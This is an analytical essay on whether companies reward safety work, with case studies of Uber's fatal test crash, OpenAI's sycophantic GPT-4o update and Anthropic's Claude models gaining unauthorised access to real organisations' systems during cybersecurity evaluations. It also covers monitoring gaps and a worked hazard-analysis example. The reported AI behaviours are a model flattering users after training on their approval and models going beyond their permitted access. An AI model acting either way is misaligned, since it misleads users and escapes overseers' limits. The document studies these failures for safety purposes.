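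When a separate assessor can block a launch, somebody else may catch the problem if an engineer with poor incentives does a careless privacy check. If the engineer decides whether anyone else looks, the same incentives affect both the check and that decision. But the change could also help. An automated assessment that lasts minutes would take much less time from feature work than a human review that lasts weeks, so engineers would have less reason to avoid it. NPR's documents describe what Meta intended, so they don't show which effect was larger.

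### A mandate to double output

Other companies have set explicit targets for how much their developers produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines 802 developers at a company with a public target of doubling output. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before they become part of the product. The paper tests whether the developers produced more code or just found ways to raise the number of pull requests.

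The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer submitted about 77 per cent more pull requests a month and changed about 125 per cent more lines. Developers did not raise the number of pull requests by splitting changes into smaller ones. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 by that month, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points.

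The other main test was timing. Output changed by only about 9 per cent at the time of the announcement, but it should have jumped soon afterwards if developers were simply responding to pressure. It rose mainly after each developer began using AI, and doubled after about nine months of use.

These results count against a crude version of the incentive argument in which people always game a target. The target may still have had an effect, because the mandate may have persuaded some developers to start using AI. Larger pull requests also don't prove that developers did more useful work, since AI can write long-winded code.

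Code output can double whether safety work rises, falls or stays the same. The paper does contain some signs of pressure on developers' time. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. An engineer who spends her evenings on feature work has less time for unscheduled, improvised testing.

If the lines of code more than double and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer also has to read more than twice as much or read less carefully. Bappy and colleagues found in their interviews and coding sessions that AI assistants shift security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, when developers are also under time pressure. An output target could therefore weaken security during review, the stage developers increasingly rely on, even if no one games the target. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing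 a company's security failures before and after it set such a target.

### Testimony from frontier laboratories

Researchers have barely studied how frontier laboratories rate their staff, so public evidence consists largely of what current and former employees say. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), an article in *Time*, reported that workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. Readers get these views third-hand, because the article describes a government-commissioned report. A co-author of that report told the magazine that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

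Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future, more capable systems, resigned in May 2024. In posts on X, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

Both accounts are testimony about a company's priorities, not about performance ratings. A laboratory may give its safety researchers too little computing power and still rate them highly for the work they manage to do. Leike's account therefore supports the claim that safety work at a frontier laboratory can lose out to products, but it does not show whether doing that work hurts a researcher's career.

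People who resign over safety are probably more dissatisfied than those who stay, so their statements can't represent the whole staff. But silence from current employees isn't evidence that they are satisfied. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four interviewees wouldn't let the researchers record the interview.

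### Companies that reward the work

Some companies do reward safety work. Deng and colleagues' review reports, citing only two studies, that counting documentation towards practitioners' performance indicators encourages them to keep up the laborious work of recording how models perform. However, this rewards practitioners for recording evaluations, which may or may not lead anyone to fix the problems found.

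A company can also hire people whose main job is responsible AI. Deng and colleagues list engineers, data scientists, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts in such posts. If the company rates these people on their safety work, they don't lose credit for doing it as Hanna does. But practitioners in several studies described design, user-research and policy roles in responsible AI as fragile and lacking job security. Others said that colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose work with more resources. Comparing how often safety specialists and product engineers are promoted would be more useful than counting job titles.

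A specialist's good rating also doesn't mean that anyone acts on her advice. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 per cent said they had made recommendations that were not carried out. The specialist may get full credit for finding a problem that an engineer would get no credit for fixing.

Some companies make safety work visible in other ways. Michael, one of Smith and colleagues' interviewees, described an internal tool in which product managers record where their data came from and what licences apply. Once a request is approved, its number goes into the product's record, and security or compliance staff can ask for it later. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required impact assessments at the start of development. A committee had to approve any product that the assessment classed as sensitive. Both practices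 make safety work a normal part of finishing a product, so developers don't have to justify the time they spend on it.

Safety work can also get credit under the existing metrics. Kate, one of the specialists in Ali and colleagues' study, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, a goal she found everyone could support. This approach helps less when the people at risk aren't users.

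Some people do safety work without these incentives. About 80 per cent of Smith and colleagues' respondents reported at least one responsible AI practice, even though many complained about their incentives. That figure includes people who had only taken a training course, so it is weak evidence of how much work they did. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that people only do work that improves their ratings.

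### Strength of the incentive argument

The incentive argument depends on all four of its premises, and some have better evidence than others. The best-supported premise is that safety work competes with launches. Specialists, product managers and developers have reported this at different companies and in different years, often when researchers were asking about something else. Their accounts aren't fully independent, since researchers tend to recruit people who already care about the subject, but it's unlikely that so many were wrong about their own day-to-day work.

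The evidence that ratings follow measured output is weaker. It consists largely of Jae's remark, Krieger's statement and Ali and colleagues' inference from company priorities. These agree with each other and with ordinary management practice, but they include no actual ratings. Safety work earns no credit at some companies but does at others, as the documentation targets show.

The least tested premise is that people do less safety work because of their ratings. An engineer may skip it because she lacks time, training or permission, and a better rating wouldn't give her any of these. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Widder and colleagues, which found that money worries, workplace culture and organisational incentives all limited software engineers' power to resolve their ethical concerns. Interviewees can describe how such pressures feel, but they can't reliably say how much safety work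 they would have done under a different rating scheme.

An experiment could test whether a rating scheme affects harm, but there are almost no controlled experiments in research on responsible AI in industry. No study found so far measures this effect. The closest evidence is Smith and colleagues' survey, which links incentives to practices but does not show that those practices made products safer.

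A large company could do much of this research itself. If it planned to add safety work to its performance criteria, it could introduce the change in randomly chosen product groups six months before the rest. Testers who didn't know which groups had changed could then attack every product in the same way and count the weaknesses they found. They wouldn't have to wait for rare real-world harm, and they could detect teams that had merely produced more paperwork. The company should also record launches and working hours, because a group might improve its safety results by releasing less or working longer. The trial would measure weaknesses rather than injuries or thefts, but it would test whether rewarding safety work makes products safer much more directly than another round of interviews would.

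## Three cases in which safety steps or measures were missing

Companies rarely explain how they decided to release or test a system, but a public failure can force them to. Failures at Uber, OpenAI and Anthropic put some of each company's procedures on record. We can ask three questions about each case. Did the process include a safety step with an owner, a measure and the power to stop the release or test? What did the company reward? What else could explain the failure? The evidence is uneven because a government agency investigated Uber, while most of what outsiders know about the other two comes from the companies themselves.

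### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if it failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

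The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time it changed the label, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. ATG had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, which it no longer could. The design relied on the operator to step in, but she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

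ATG employed more than 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The NTSB found that the head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was responsible for safety in addition to running the test programme.

Operators did have at least three weeks of training, and ATG banned phones at the wheel and installed cameras that filmed the operators. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a problem. ATG couldn't tell investigators how often it had checked, because it recorded only the checks that turned up an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Without the number of checks, nobody could tell whether that was an emergency, as it would have been in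 20 checks, or fairly reassuring, as it would have been in 20,000. ATG could have had a safety metric by reviewing a random sample of its existing video each week and counting the checks and infractions.

ATG also encouraged operators to report their own violations. Using a phone while operating a car was a firing offence, so an operator who had done it had good reason to keep quiet. (In practice, ATG fired nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.)

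ATG had removed two other safeguards. Volvo builds this model with automatic emergency braking, but ATG switched that off during tests because Volvo's radar and its own might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that the standard car might have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly. In September and October 2017, ATG cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators.

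Each change had a respectable reason, but the delay before braking, the missing provision for jaywalkers and the disabled Volvo system all made safety depend more on the operator's attention. ATG had also removed the colleague who could have noticed that she wasn't paying attention. Someone responsible for assessing the whole test programme might have seen this. Jaywalkers were also foreseeable, since ATG's own trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for them.

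People may have missed the danger because the record was clean, as the theory of the normalisation of deviance would predict. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, even 50,000 identical trips without a death would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk of a death was below about 1 in 17,000 per trip. The trips also weren't identical, because there were two people in the car until the autumn of 2017.

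The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against inattention as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes it named were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests.

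Still, a company that has 254 operators monitoring a machine that seldom fails should expect some of them to stop paying attention. The NTSB cites decades of research on "automation complacency", which finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. This operator was also breaking a rule she had learned in training by watching a show. A safety manager couldn't have made her obey it, but regular checks of the video might well have caught her, and knowing about them might have deterred her.

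There is much less evidence about incentives. The NTSB mentions that ATG had a rewards programme based on overall job performance, but doesn't explain what counted as good performance. The clearest sign of pressure for output is that ATG used one operator per car partly to run more cars. But this doesn't show how ATG rated the manager who made the decision, or whether anyone who objected would have lost a bonus.

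ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. ATG also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and let any employee request a suspension of testing over a safety concern. Because employees could request a suspension but not impose one, this right wouldn't be enough under the four tests to bring a safety practice inside the process.

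According to ATG's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash. In August 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that Uber had also promised to publish more safety information. But ATG changed its software, staffing, supervision and organisation at about the same time, and drove far less dangerous routes, so its later record can't show which changes mattered.

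### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI had a more developed process in April 2025 than ATG had in 2018, but it still released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had to withdraw within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

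Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block the launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

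The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease, and it launched the model. It later said this was "the wrong call".

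OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model. But that research hadn't become part of the release process, and no step in the process required anyone to check for sycophancy.

Theft counts are useless to the furniture retailer because thefts are too rare to compare. OpenAI could collect plenty of ratings, but its A/B test failed because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so their approval can rise as the flattery gets worse. Testing with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident of the wrong conclusion.

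The test was also a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on various signals, and for this update it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

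This looks like the multitask problem with a model in place of the worker, since rewarding what users liked made the model less candid. Neither post discusses the engineers' goals, and a training signal is not evidence of how a company rates its staff, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers were seeking approval too.

As with the retailer's head of product, it isn't clear whether managers would have delayed the launch because of a bad sycophancy score. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the problem may have come from the combination. OpenAI adds that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this use a main focus.

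Hindsight also makes it easy to give the testers too much credit. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural flaw, and that at least one tester feels uneasy about 80 per cent of the flawed updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, testers would be uneasy about eight flawed ones and 27 sound ones. If a company cancelled every launch that made a tester uneasy, about three in four cancellations would be mistakes. If it instead tested those updates for a few more days, most of the false alarms would cause only a short delay. In April 2025, somebody could have asked the testers what felt off, written test conversations in which a user proposes an obviously bad plan, and counted how often the old and new versions went along with it.

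OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. This is a considerable change because it makes weaker-looking evidence a formal reason to stop a release. But OpenAI published the commitment within a week of beginning to withdraw the update, so the post can't show how managers behave when a tester objects shortly before a launch.

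OpenAI's monitoring after the release worked better. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The people monitoring the live model evidently had enough influence to get it withdrawn, which the testers had lacked a few days earlier.

### Anthropic's safety tests

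In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Laboratories run such tests to find out how much damage an attacker could do with a model, and they switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure its full ability. Anthropic ran these tests regularly before releases as a safety practice, but it had no safety step for the tests themselves.

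Anthropic's partner in the evaluations was an outside company, Irregular. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* attributes the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It lists other measures it should have had, including a process for verifying that a closed environment really was closed. Either company could have made that check, and the misunderstanding suggests that each left it to the other.

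Anthropic also didn't notice the incidents when they occurred. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The earliest incident Anthropic found was about three months old by then. Casar's office argues that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

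The review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records that turned out to involve internet access. In August, while assembling material for outside investigators, Anthropic came across those records and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Checking only a sample of runs can easily miss problems this rare. SC Media reports that the first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If reviewers had picked 10 per cent of the runs at random and recognised every problem they saw, they would have had a 53 per cent chance (0.9^6) of missing all six. If they had picked half, the chance would have been under 2 per cent. Because software reads the runs, checking all of them may be affordable, and a laboratory could reserve human reviewers for those the software flags.

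Anthropic was quick to stop external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stop internal ones, and suspend the riskier part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for several weeks. It restarted the evaluations with new rules, which it also asked outside testers to follow. Testers should confirm that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, tell the model in writing what is off limits, and monitor each run continuously so that they can end it if the model goes beyond those limits. The rules establish when a run should be stopped and who can stop it, but Anthropic doesn't say who on its own staff is responsible for a partner's compliance.

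Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work before it knew about the incidents. It began this effort in early April 2026 because it thought its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers moved as well, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

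In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month because its staff had been producing them faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review, in effect a release gate, before it could be used in training again. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use too long.

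Anthropic appears to have given safety work some time and status. But the earliest of the incidents disclosed in July also dates from April, and Anthropic says the effort left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Engineers with plenty of time and their managers' full support can still overlook a hazard that nobody has included in their task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer analysis, it partly withdrew this and also attributed them to misalignment, meaning faults in the models' own behaviour. It suspects that flaws in training contributed, though it hasn't found a single root cause. The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and a better-behaved model might have done no harm even without that isolation.

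The second explanation involves a missing measure as well as a missing step. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe because none of them reproduced the kind of confusing situation the models encountered. The company has since added tests that do, but it thinks the more general problem of designing tests that predict how a model will behave in use remains unsolved.

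### How far the cases support the argument

| | Uber's ATG, 2018 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety step | Training and rules for operators, but no formal safety plan | Several checks before release, none for sycophancy | Evaluations before release, but no reliable check that they were isolated |
| Owner | Head of operations, as an extra duty | Not stated for sycophancy | Unclear between two companies |
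| Measure | Infractions found, without the number of checks | Users' approval and automated tests | A sample of records, reviewed afterwards |
| Power to stop | No dedicated safety manager to exercise it | Safety evaluations could block a launch; testers' unease was advisory | Live monitoring of some high-risk evaluations only |
| What the company rewarded | "Overall job performance" | Not stated | Not stated |

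The Uber case best supports the claim that protection depends on chance when a safety step is missing. Supervisors mostly looked at an operator's video only if somebody had reported her, and nobody had reported this operator. The Anthropic case supports the claim more narrowly. The company did a lot of organised safety work, but it found the incidents only because another laboratory's announcement prompted it to look.

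OpenAI's case is the closest real counterpart to Hanna's argument with the head of product, because OpenAI acted on favourable figures despite a concern it had not measured. It is weaker evidence about missing steps, since the testers responsible for noticing such problems did notice something. At Uber, the lack of a measure made it easier to overlook what operators were doing, but nobody there is known to have raised a safety concern and been overruled because of favourable figures.

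At all three companies, some people already knew about the hazard. ATG trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy, and Anthropic had published milder examples of the same faults in its models. *Unsafe at any AUC* finds that organisations in older disasters also knew of the risks and failed to act on them. This fits the high awareness that Gao and colleagues found among developers. But a large organisation discusses many risks, most of which never cause an accident, and an investigator who knows the outcome will naturally pick out the one that did.

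The claim about personal incentives has much less support. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists incentives among the recurring causes of accidents because they can draw people's effort away from assessing risk and towards new functions. Uber's wish to run more cars and OpenAI's trust in users' approval are consistent with that, but they concern company priorities. None of the three accounts shows that anyone's rating or promotion suffered because of safety work. Anthropic's case is even slight evidence against the claim, since a serious gap remained although the company had suspended most new product work for the sake of security.

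The lack of any mention of ratings isn't strong evidence that they played no part. A company explaining its own failure can admit to a missing test without much embarrassment because it can announce the new test in the same post, but it has less reason to publish the goals of the managers who approved the launch. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recommends the NTSB as a model for AI oversight because it is independent of both industry and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. Even so, accident investigators usually start with what happened in the car and may never examine performance reviews.

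After its failure, each company added steps, measures or powers to stop, but these remedies don't establish what caused the failure either, because a company under public criticism tends to add whatever its critics say was missing. Like Challenger and the 737 MAX, these cases are known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such gaps lead to harm.

Someone with access to internal records could learn more about incentives. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic says its employees may share confidential information with METR. METR could ask employees what goals they had that quarter, and whether anybody would have got credit for checking a partner's network settings.

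## Putting safety steps into the development process

The furniture retailer can add most of the missing safety steps without hiring anybody, because they fit into the team's existing meetings and documents. Only the release gate is new. Suppose the team is about to build automatic refunds, and its manager has included safety work in the sprint plan.

### Asking what could go wrong

The sprint starts with a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the product could hurt someone. On the first morning, Hanna, the product owner, another engineer and someone from customer service spend 90 minutes going through a list of the agent's actions. For each action, they ask what would happen if the agent did it for the wrong person, did it twice, got the amount wrong or failed to do it. Chemical engineers use similar prompts in a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study) to examine a plant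 pipe by pipe. The group soon finds that a stranger could have another customer's refund sent to his own card, that a customer could collect one refund from the agent and a second from a human, and that the agent could wrongly tell someone that she has no right to a refund.

AI teams have often found formal hazard analysis hard to use. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who worked on or taught the engineering of complex systems. One had devised a method and tried it at a company, which liked its reasoning but found it too complicated for the team's timeline. Another said that as soon as a team finishes reviewing a system, it has to start again. One team left its designer out of these discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Eight half-hour interviews can't show how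 common such problems are. However, the much larger review by Deng and colleagues also found that toolkits and guidelines have spread faster than versions adapted to particular products and stages of work.

General guidance therefore needs translating into specific actions that Hanna can examine, such as "the agent pays a refund". A principle such as "our AI is fair" gives her very little to act on. However, a list the group writes itself may miss whole kinds of harm, such as worse service for customers who write poor English. The two specialists at headquarters could help by keeping a page of hazards that other teams have found, for the group to read after finishing its own list.

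The next day, the product owner turns each hazard into a requirement on the team's work list, or writes down why the team accepts the risk and signs her name. Each requirement has to be specific enough to test. "The agent pays refunds only to the card that paid for the order" meets that standard, while "refunds must be secure" is too vague. The team will find few proven methods to copy, as Ge and colleagues found limited evidence from real engineering work on agents.

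### Letting an AI draft the list

A language model can produce a list of hazards in a minute. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes what may go wrong if an analyst starts from that list. The analyst will tend to search within the AI's categories, spend most of the time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard of their own that the AI didn't list. A manager who sees how quickly the draft appeared may also shorten the time for the whole analysis. Siddique calls the resulting narrowing of what people consider a "competence shadow".

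The paper's main result comes from a mathematical model. In its example, an engineer working alone would find 85 per cent of the hazards and an AI 65 per cent. An engineer who starts from the AI's list keeps 80 per cent of the possible hazards in view, has 30 per cent of her effort left for looking beyond the list, and holds on to 70 per cent of what she finds there. Her manager then cuts the analysis from 40 hours to 24, which leaves 60 per cent of her ability. Her chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is

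0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086

Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or about 68 per cent of the hazards, so she would have done better alone. If she makes her own list first and then asks the AI for gaps, they find about 90 per cent in this model.

However, the 90 per cent assumes that she has her full 40 hours. If the manager makes the same cut, she finds only 51 per cent by herself, and the formula gives about 67 per cent for the two together, no better than starting from the AI's list. Restoring the hours without changing the order raises 68 per cent only to 70. On these assumptions, the retailer needs to protect both the order of work and her hours.

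Siddique chose the numbers as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them among safety engineers. The model also assumes that cutting an engineer's time by 40 per cent reduces their ability by 40 per cent, although people probably find the obvious hazards early. A better AI would change the answer too. The paper's text says that starting from the AI's list does no harm once the AI finds 74 per cent of hazards, but its formula gives about 84. Siddique does cite some evidence for the general worry, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance made performance 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The retailer can take a simple precaution by having people write their list first and keeping the 90 minutes in the plan.

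### Building the test with the feature

Hanna writes her simulated thefts alongside the refund code, while she can still change the design. The first set takes about three days to write, and in later sprints she only adds new tricks. But the whole set has to run again after every change because, as Ge and colleagues point out, a new prompt, model or tool can alter behaviour the team had already accepted.

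The definition of done now also requires that every hazard on the list has either a passing test or a signed acceptance of the risk, and that the agent gives in to no more than four of the 200 simulated theft attempts. The head of product chose that limit and can revise it.

People can tick such boxes without doing the work. A consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organisations carry out hazard analysis mainly to placate their newer recruits. The retailer can make box-ticking harder by asking for results that someone else can reproduce. A colleague who didn't write the tests reruns them and spends an hour trying his own tricks. If his tricks regularly work where the official tests passed, the tests are out of date. The manager should also be suspicious if the opening sessions of several sprints in a row produce no new requirements, although a sprint that only changes the colour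 of a button may not need one.

### Choosing who can say no

Besides the definition of done for each piece of work, the retailer has a release gate for the version that customers will get. Ruth, the head of fraud prevention, makes the release decision, and she doesn't report to the head of product. On the last day of the sprint, she receives one page with the hazards, the test results and the risks that the team wants to accept. She can approve the release, hold it, or approve a limited version, for example with automatic refunds only up to $50. If she doesn't answer, the release waits, whereas the team used to email headquarters and launch without a reply. A deputy decides when she is away.

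Ruth is also biased, because executives will blame her for thefts but won't thank her for quick refunds. She may hold back harmless features, so the head of product can appeal to the chief executive, who has to answer in writing.

Knowing the product well conflicts with judging it freely. A safety specialist inside Hanna's team would understand how the agent looks up orders, but she would also have to delay the work of people she sits with every day, and their manager might write her performance review. Ruth is freer to object, but she knows less and depends on what the team shows her. The retailer splits the job so that the team looks for hazards and Ruth decides whether the result is good enough. This works only if she can read any log and run any test herself. Even then, she isn't independent of the retailer, which pays both her and the team.

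### Watching what happens next

After the launch, a named engineer checks 50 random refunds and address changes each week, and contacts the account holders through their old contact details to ask whether they made the request. The team also has to record what the agent did at each step. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic learned the need for such records with Claude Research, a system in which several agents search together. Users complained that it missed readily available facts, but the developers couldn't tell whether its queries, its choice of sources or its tools were at fault until they added detailed tracing.

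The team turns every confirmed theft into a new simulated conversation and adds the theft to the hazard list for the first morning of the next sprint. If two thefts are discovered in a day, the engineer on duty can switch off automatic refunds without asking Ruth. Switching them off by mistake does little harm, because customers can still get a refund from a human.

### What the steps cost

The eight people have 640 working hours in a sprint. These are rough estimates for the invented team:

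| Step | When | Hours in the first sprint | Hours in later sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Day 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Writing safety requirements | Day 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Building safeguards, such as an identity check | Days 2–8 | 20 | 6 |
| Writing and running simulated attacks | Days 3–8 | 24 | 5 |
| Checking the definition of done | Day 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Release gate | Day 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring | After release | 4 | 3 |
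| Total | | 60 | 20 |

The team spends about 9 per cent of its time on safety in the first sprint and about 3 per cent in later ones, which is 15 minutes a day for each person. The estimates needn't be exact, since in the earlier 40-hour example any requirement between 10 and 20 hours served the retailer nearly as well as the ideal one.

Safety steps do slow releases. Most of the first sprint's hours fall on Hanna, who has only 80, so refunds will launch about a week late unless colleagues take over some of her work. Her manager has to remove those hours from the feature plan, or the team will probably cut corners as the engineers in Repenning and Sterman's study did. How Hanna's rating should treat the delay is a separate problem. A delay may be worth it for a feature that pays out money but not for one that recommends cushions, so the team could use a shorter process for low-risk changes.

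### Microsoft's precedent in security

Microsoft added similar steps to its development process on a much larger scale, to protect its software from attackers. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through its products in 2001. In January 2002, Bill Gates told staff in a memo to choose security over new features when the two conflicted, and the company soon paused ordinary work on Windows to train developers and search for flaws. This work grew into the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Microsoft made compulsory in 2004 for most of its products exposed to attack.

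The SDL attaches security tasks to each phase of development. Teams write security requirements at the start. During design they do threat modelling, working out what an attacker might want and how they could get it. Programmers avoid a list of banned functions and scan their code with automated tools, and testers feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Before release, an adviser from outside the product team conducts a final security review. If the adviser and the team can't agree, the product doesn't ship unless senior executives decide otherwise. The team also has its own security champion, so Microsoft gets knowledge from someone inside the team and judgement from someone outside it, much as the retailer does with Hanna and Ruth.

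Microsoft reported large drops in disclosed vulnerabilities. It counted 119 in the first year of Windows XP, released in 2001, and 66 in the first year of Windows Vista, which had gone through the full SDL. In SQL Server, its database software, the count over three years fell from 34 for the 2000 edition to three for the 2005 edition.

These figures are encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Microsoft did the counting and chose which products to publicise. Successive versions also differed in their code, tools and staff, and no comparable group of teams worked without the SDL. The number of disclosed flaws also depends on how hard outsiders look for them. Security research was growing, which should have raised Vista's count, but XP still had far more users in 2007 and was the more attractive target. Fewer flaws don't necessarily mean less harm. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers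 from late 2008 through a flaw that the SDL's checks had missed.

The history is better evidence that a large commercial company can make such steps routine and still release products. The practical methods apply less well to AI. Many security flaws are of known types that a tool can recognise in code, but no tool can scan an agent's code to determine how easily a thief could deceive it.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

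Frontier laboratories have started to adopt safety cases, a more demanding version of Ruth's one page. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but that the debate about applying them to frontier AI is still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that frontier developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal does not cover companies like the retailer, which build products on frontier models.

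A small safety case for the refund agent would begin with the claim that strangers can't obtain customers' refunds. The argument would be that the agent sends refunds only to the original card, and the evidence would be a review of the payment code and the 200 simulated thefts. Writing this down exposes the assumption that a thief can't first change the card on the account, and somebody can then test it.

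A safety case can also become elaborate box-ticking, so it needs a reviewer who tries to prove it wrong. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had treated the safety case largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

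On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines recommend tamper-proof records, alerts that automatically pause a training run, and thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. They don't cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

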